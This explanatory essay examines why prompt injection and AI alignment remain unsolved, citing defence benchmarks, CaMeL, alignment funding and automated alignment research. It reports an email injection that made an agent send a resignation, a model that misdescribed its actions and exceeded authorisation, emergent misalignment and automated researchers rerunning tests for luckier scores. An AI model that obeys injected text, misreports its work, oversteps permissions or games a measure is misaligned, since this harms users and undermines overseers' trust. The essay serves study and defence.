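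A database handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers can pass a visitor's text to it in a form that it will never execute. A language model receives everything as a single series of *tokens*, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train it to prioritize the user's instructions, but this only makes it less likely to follow instructions that appear in the data.

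SQL injection fits the incentive explanation well. Programmers could prevent it, but few websites had done so when attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins for programmers' habits to improve. The explanation fits prompt injection less well, because no equally complete remedy exists.

Developers have good commercial reasons to look for a solution to prompt injection. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that the flaw makes it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated public contests in which people try to hijack agents. The security company Gray Swan runs these contests with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and several developers are also sponsoring a bounty with large prizes.

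OpenAI has built an AI attacker to find weaknesses in the agent inside its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one successful attack. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

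David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar judgement from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation. OpenAI's statement could be partly self-serving. It compares prompt injection to online scams, and The Decoder objects that this shifts responsibility onto users. But the British agency does not sell agents, and the tests of defences support its view.

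### What happens when attackers adapt

Many defences look effective until somebody designs an attack specifically for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to obtain forbidden answers. Most of the inventors had reported that attacks almost never worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. One defence marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and another repeats the user's request after the text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, compared with over 95% for adapted attacks.

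The researchers deliberately used a lot of computing power, so their results don't show what an attack would cost a criminal. Attacks that use less computing power also work, though less often. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve each attack over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on one small model, but 28% of the improved attacks succeeded.

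Without any defence, fixed attacks on the same model succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. These attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 64% and 43% for the two more precise kinds of request. An attacker can make a harmful to-do item look like the others, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands may miss it.

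The best models resist prompt injection much better than the weakest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. The attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and usually had to keep the user from noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance.

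If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The contest probably overstates the danger of a single attempt, because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and real attackers usually can't. But successes kept pace with attempts throughout, so there was no sign that working attacks were running out. This is weaker evidence than if bugs kept turning up while someone was fixing them, because the developers were not repairing their models during the contest.

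Collecting more attacks does not necessarily produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attackers. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, and researchers trained a copy of a small model on each collection. At worst, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other copy in 11. The larger collection apparently contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons.

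### Broken defences in image recognition

Defences against *adversarial examples* failed in the same way long before anyone built AI agents. In 2013 researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. In a well-known case from 2014, a classifier mistook a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Many people proposed defences, and others soon broke them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered images. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading conference, and fully or partly broke seven. Two years later researchers broke 13 more, even though the inventors had tried to test each defence against attacks adapted to it.

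Academic incentives explain some of this record, because a researcher who tests a new defence gently is more likely to have a success to publish. But better testing mostly exposed weak defences without producing strong ones. When attackers could make tiny changes to a standard set of small images, the best classifiers of 2024 still misclassified about a quarter of them. Researchers have methods that guarantee correct answers for very small changes, but these usually reduce accuracy. No similar guarantee covers everything an attacker might write in an email, because nobody can define a "small change" to an email's meaning precisely enough.

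### Safer designs and what they cost

Developers can make a system safer by assuming that someone will fool the model and limiting the harm that can follow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed to keep secrets from a persistent attacker. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works well for a known secret because a program can search for it, but it is much harder to write code that decides whether an email serves the user's purpose.

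CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, protects an agent's actions more generally. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which can't take any actions, reads the untrusted material. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, a hidden instruction in the notes could spoil the summary but could not add a step that sends the notes to a stranger. The owner can also set rules about who may receive private data.

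This design makes the agent less flexible. The planning model has to choose the possible steps before the agent reads the material, so the agent can't simply follow a to-do list it finds there. In its inventors' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of tasks completed more than any other defence on four of their five models. Two other designs that restrict an agent's actions lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points in the main comparison, though some of the researchers who ran that comparison had invented one of them.

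The protection can also disappear when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague. One agent fetched the details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted whatever the coordinator sent and so also emailed the details to an outsider.

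The researchers fixed this by sending data and instructions between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the fix. The fix, too, made the agents somewhat less useful, but the strongest models lost much less usefulness than most of the others, so safe design may reduce usefulness less as models improve.

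Prompt injection therefore supports both explanations. Difficulty explains why the model remains easy to fool. Incentives matter too, because a company that bore every loss could still refuse to give such a model access to a bank account. One simple rule would limit an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. According to The Record, the rule's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Developers who sell agents more powerful than the rule would allow are accepting a known risk, and their customers bear part of it.

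### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, having already paid most of the product's cost. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Internal tests had found that the model described its own actions less accurately than earlier models did, and that it went beyond what users had authorised.

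*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes continued without permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. OpenAI did not yet know why the model's behavior had worsened.

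This is good evidence of difficulty. OpenAI wanted a product it could sell, had expert staff and had spent the summer dealing with agents that exceeded their limits, yet it still trained a model that was worse in this respect than the one before. A merely careless company would also have been less likely to find the problem or delay the release because of it.

But the decision doesn't prove that nobody knew how to prevent the problem. Hurried training or badly designed practice tasks could have produced the same behaviour, and OpenAI meant to keep the underlying model and train it differently. The cause was probably haste if a few weeks of more careful work are enough to fix the problem, but difficulty is the better explanation if it keeps returning in new forms. OpenAI also had an unusual reason for caution, since Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new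 models without independent oversight. The public accounts rest largely on what OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal, and they don't include how often the model misbehaved.

### Whether mathematics rules out alignment

Some researchers claim that no amount of care could settle whether a model is aligned. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can decide for every possible model whether it is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

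As with other software, a developer needs an answer only for its own model and can choose a design that makes the question easier to answer. Melo and colleagues themselves recommend building alignment into the system's architecture and making sure the system always stops. Similarly, people can still prove a great many particular statements despite Gödel's theorem.

A model that reads a limited amount of text and writes a limited answer is also a finite system, so in principle someone could check every input. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A proof could cover them all without trying each one, but it would need an exact definition of aligned behaviour, which Rice's and Gödel's theorems assume but nobody has. These practical obstacles would remain even without the theorems.

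### How hard the experts think it is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute now called MIRI, thinks developers will almost certainly fail to align AI with present methods. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that training shapes a system's behavior only in practice situations and doesn't determine its goals once it becomes much more capable. He also argues that developers can't safely test a system that could overpower them, so they have to succeed on the first attempt that matters. Yet he thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. This is close to a pure difficulty explanation, because he thinks only knowledge is missing.

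Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, agrees that the danger is serious but expects more chances to learn from weaker systems. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) left open whether alignment is easy, very hard or impossible, and proposed research to find out.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), put the risk of catastrophic takeover at about 1%. They point out that developers can examine and adjust every number inside a model, which nobody can do to a human brain, and that models learn human values from the text they train on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect AI to stay under control, through ordinary measures such as audits and limited access, and they doubt that the models themselves must be perfect.

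The optimists are right that current models understand human wishes well, but o3's answers to METR show that a model can understand a wish and still act against it. Developers can adjust every number in a model, but that doesn't mean they know which ones to change. Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to test, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist. The main disagreement is about whether lessons from systems that people can still switch off will apply to systems they can't. Today's failures do not settle this, but they make it hard to believe that alignment is already easy.

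### Whether incentives chose methods that are hard to inspect

Digital had a well-isolated computer system in the 1980s and dropped it because too few customers wanted it. AI has no clear counterpart to that system. Programs built from hand-written rules were easier to inspect, but they could not hold an open-ended conversation or write useful software on request. *Neural networks*, which learn by adjusting large sets of numbers, overtook hand-designed methods in an academic image-recognition contest in 2012, before the present commercial race. Companies then spent heavily on networks because they worked, so better incentives alone would probably not have produced an equally capable system that people could understand.

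Incentives have had more influence on how developers use neural networks. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, so a monitor can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from rival developers, warned that this advantage is fragile. A future model might reason in numbers that people can't read. If that made it cheaper or more capable, a developer in a race would have a strong reason to switch, even though its safety staff would lose one of their best tools. Monitoring would then be harder because of a developer's choice, like the choice to let most Windows programs run with administrator privileges.

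### What software engineers have that AI developers lack

People securing a program can usually write down at least part of what it must never do. The seL4 team, for example, proved its code against an exact specification. AI developers have documents in ordinary English, and people interpret key words such as "helpful" and "harmful" differently.

Software engineers can also repair a flaw where it occurs. Google could fix Markup by making it delete the cropped data, with little risk of affecting the calendar. But a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that all its tasks share. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including advice that machines should enslave people. A developer that corrects one fault by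 further training therefore has to test the whole model again.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved some properties of very small neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the general behaviour of a large language model.

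Engineers may be able to verify the ordinary software around a model, as they verified the seL4 microkernel. CaMeL's software would be a good candidate, since Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can lose track of some data an attacker has influenced. A proof could then guarantee that an agent without permission to send email never sends any. If the agent does have permission, the proof would not show that it sends the email its user wanted.

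## Whether more money and talent could buy solutions to alignment

Alignment may still be unsolved partly because so few people work on it. If many more researchers could solve it, incentives would largely explain why it remains unsolved, since a developer that doesn't pay for the harm its models cause has less reason to fund research that prevents it. If more researchers would make little difference, the case for technical difficulty is stronger.

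### How much money and how many people

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and gives the figures since then. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and the totals in the table are sums of its estimates.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What it includes |
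|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | $351 million | over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security, and recruiting and training people |
| Manifund's 13 funders | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion | AI safety of all kinds, with some money counted twice |
| Staff of AI safety organisations | about 1,100 | no figure | Technical and non-technical staff, in full-time equivalents |

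No row measures alignment research alone. The funding totals also leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams. Manifund has no 2025 figure for two of the funders, so the growth looks slightly faster than it was. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

The staff figure comes from *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, and covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. Just over half of the 1,100 did technical work. The same page cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI risks, counting people at large developers and universities.

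Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025, while headcount rose by 22%. Much more money may follow. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and asks how much of that money AI safety could use well.

### What ten times as many researchers would produce

A simple model makes research output proportional to

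*N*^*β*

where *N* is the number of researchers and *β* measures how well output keeps up as the field grows. *β* is usually below 1, because people duplicate each other's work and the most suitable people tend to join first. If *β* is 0.4, ten times as many researchers produce 2.5 times the output. If it is 0.75, they produce 5.6 times. Work that would take the present field 20 years would then take about eight years or about three and a half. These exponents are illustrative, since nobody has measured *β* for alignment.

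Research can also become harder as a field gets older. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity had also fallen in farming and medicine. These findings don't give a value for *β*, because they compare researchers at different times rather than small and large teams at the same time. Alignment is a young field, so it may still have easier ideas left. But alignment researchers have no measure of progress similar to counting transistors.

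### What money can buy

Some alignment research needs a lot of computing power, which money buys directly. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets and salaries high enough to attract the best people. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. They also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

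Money can also support work that developers neglect. Developers have a commercial reason to fix failures their customers notice, but less reason to study methods that would matter only if today's approach to building AI changed. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research outside the companies from a pool of over £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, arguing that outsiders should do foundational work in case today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the project, so it depends partly on companies whose methods its researchers may need to criticise.

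The project's individual grants are small by the standards of AI companies. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. That can pay for theoretical work by a small team, but not for training a large model.

### Too few people to direct the work

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff handle its $1 billion of AI grants, or about $13 million per person. Another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, expects to give away $40 million with about one full-time staff member.

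Coefficient Giving has responded by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving agreed to give $10 million towards a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions get money to good researchers sooner but leave less time to notice a bad plan.

New researchers also need direction. A funder can hire 100 able graduates within a year, but it can't give them ten years' experience of which ideas fail. Higher salaries may move experienced people between organisations without increasing their number, although it would help if they moved from making models more capable to making them safer.

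### Funding what is easy to show

A shortage of experienced people might ease with time, but extra money could worsen the problem described in John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that most of the field works on easier problems instead of the ones that need solving, like a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

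Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to make a model reveal what it knows, realises she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob studies *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right, and produces some small, visible results. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters, but because of these results Bob continues and funders keep paying him.

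Suppose a funder starts 80 easy projects and 20 hard ones, and after a year renews only those with visible results. If 80% of the easy projects and 5% of the hard ones have visible results, the funder renews 64 easy projects and one hard one. If it doubled its budget and kept the same rule, it would renew 128 easy projects and two hard ones. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a funder could greatly increase its spending and still support almost no work on the hardest problems.

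Wentworth also blames developers' incentives. A chief executive who wants to race will prefer safety experts whose theories allow it, so commercial pressure can influence which research looks respectable. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community largely separate from the current field.

The essay assumes that most alignment research avoids the hard problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. Its account of selection is convincing, but as Wentworth admits, the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. A critical review published with the essay argues that much of what he dislikes is a sensible preference for solvable problems. It adds that most work in many fields is poor, but a few people still do good work. The review also disputes his view of who enters the field.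 In recent rounds of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, only about a fifth of participants were undergraduates.

Other critics think theorists are the ones taking the wrong approach, because without experiments, abstract work can go wrong for years without anyone noticing. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Without an agreed test of success, a funder can't easily tell whether a theorist with no results is close to a breakthrough or stuck, or whether an experimenter with many results has learned anything important.

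Wentworth makes an exception for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. He thinks it could plausibly solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have. To do the same work in a tenth of the time, the field would need about 22 times as many researchers if *β* is 0.75 and 316 times as many if it is 0.4. Starting from 600 technical researchers, that means roughly 13,000 or 190,000 people.

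### What prizes bought

A prize lets a funder pay for a solution without deciding in advance who is likely to find it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem Alice abandoned. The Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the right answer. For every training method the Center had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would know the answer and still give a bad one.

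The first round of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in all, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)* (2026) reports that nobody has claimed the larger prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 for a solution.

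The contest produced many ideas, at about $1,400 per proposal, but no solution. This is only weak evidence that money can't buy one, because the largest prize would pay an experienced researcher for less than a year and the contest lasted about two months. A more basic obstacle was that success was hard to judge. A counterexample proves that a proposal fails, but a proposal may still be wrong even if the judges can't think of one. Google's bug bounty didn't have this problem, because an engineer can reproduce a reported flaw.

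A newer prize avoids this difficulty by paying for an action. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts a system in which frontier developers inspect each other under independent supervision. Judges can check whether the inspections took place, but it is harder for them to check whether the inspections made anything safer.

### Paying for automated researchers

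If AI systems can do alignment research, funders can buy research hours without finding more people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. This setup imitates the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full ability.

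Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The automated researchers reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and less well on programming, but it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

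Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems in August. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce in small models:

- agreeing with users' false beliefs
- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying prompt injections
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source does not support
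- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw each other's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. A separate program then measured, on each of three to five public tests, how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so the researchers could not succeed by neglecting a test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

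Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea on each one, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

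The comparison gives automated research an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the winning automated method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, and the scores were noisy. Anthropic's chart for deception shows automated research closing 85% of the gap and human research closing 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's methods, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

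The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, excluding the cost of training the models, and a human researcher costs $150 an hour. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 48 hours each cost $960, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it found a method that used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the 65% came from the same kind of audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score, and it covered only the ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

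### Why success on measurable failures may not carry over

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Experts can check the answers to some research questions, such as whether a program works. But people often misjudge others, such as what a set of test results implies about a more capable model, and nobody can check those answers safely.

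Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing all three. If they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%. AI systems that do research are likely to share blind spots if they are built from the same model. They may also make mistakes that no person would make, and training them to please human reviewers tends to leave in place the mistakes that reviewers miss.

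The August study may have had this kind of blind spot, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues note that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a more determined AI researcher would cheat or be caught.

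In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. With a very capable AI system, the correction might come only after release, when the system could already have done great harm. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want AI systems that do research to be reliable at tasks people find hard to check before anyone depends on them for those tasks. Irving, a co-author of the paper, now has $160 million to spend on alignment research at Resolution.

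### Security money that bought results

DARPA's HACMS programme is a good example of what research money can achieve. Its protected helicopter resisted an attack from the helicopter's own camera software. DARPA wanted vehicle software that was "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties", and engineers could state these requirements precisely and prove that the software met them. The programme considered only remote attackers, but assumed they had the source code and design documents. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

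*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers first spent six weeks testing the program's original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Over the next 16 months, researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new system had no memory-safety errors and would reject any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender.

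The attackers then had another six weeks with the new source code and could not break in. The secured quadcopter was slightly less useful, because only about 80% of its satellite navigation worked. Later work protected existing vehicles without completely rebuilding them. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares this to strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry now use the tools.

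Fisher and colleagues worked on the programme, so their account is not independent, and six weeks without a successful attack does not prove that no attack would work. But the same kind of test had quickly exposed weaknesses in the original quadcopter, so the result is much better evidence than a list of papers or trained staff.

HACMS might have achieved much less with the same money 20 years earlier. When it began, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler already existed, and tools for solving logical problems had become much faster. On the same computer, the best tool of 2011 needed about 40 seconds for a set of problems that took the best tool of 2002 about 1,000 seconds. The HACMS researchers also didn't have to recover their costs from reluctant customers, unlike the companies that pursued Orange Book ratings.

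### What a funder should ask for

Funding is most likely to work when someone outside the project can check the result, useful methods already exist, and a mistaken result would do little damage before anyone discovered it. Several parts of alignment come close to meeting these conditions, including limiting what agents can do, monitoring, and reducing failures that already have good tests. A funder could reasonably spend heavily on these, including on automated researchers, but should still ask applicants what they would do with half the money, because returns may fall quickly as spending rises.

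Before paying, the funder should agree with the team on what counts as failure and have someone else keep part of the test secret. It should also pay skilled attackers to try to break the result, with full access to the design and enough time to adapt. A method that works on a small model should be tested again on a larger one, since the best method from Anthropic's April study made no clear difference to a production model.

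When a problem has no test, a funder can't buy a solution in the same way, but it can pay a few teams with different assumptions to work on the problem for several years. It should ask each team what evidence would make it change direction, and reward teams that explain clearly why an approach failed. Under those terms, Alice could have published what she learned about her problem before leaving the field.

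Better tests may be the best use of extra money, because automated researchers can try hundreds of methods once a good test exists. A funder can check a new test by having one team secretly train a fault into a model and seeing whether another team finds it using the test. Success is only partial evidence that the test works, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.
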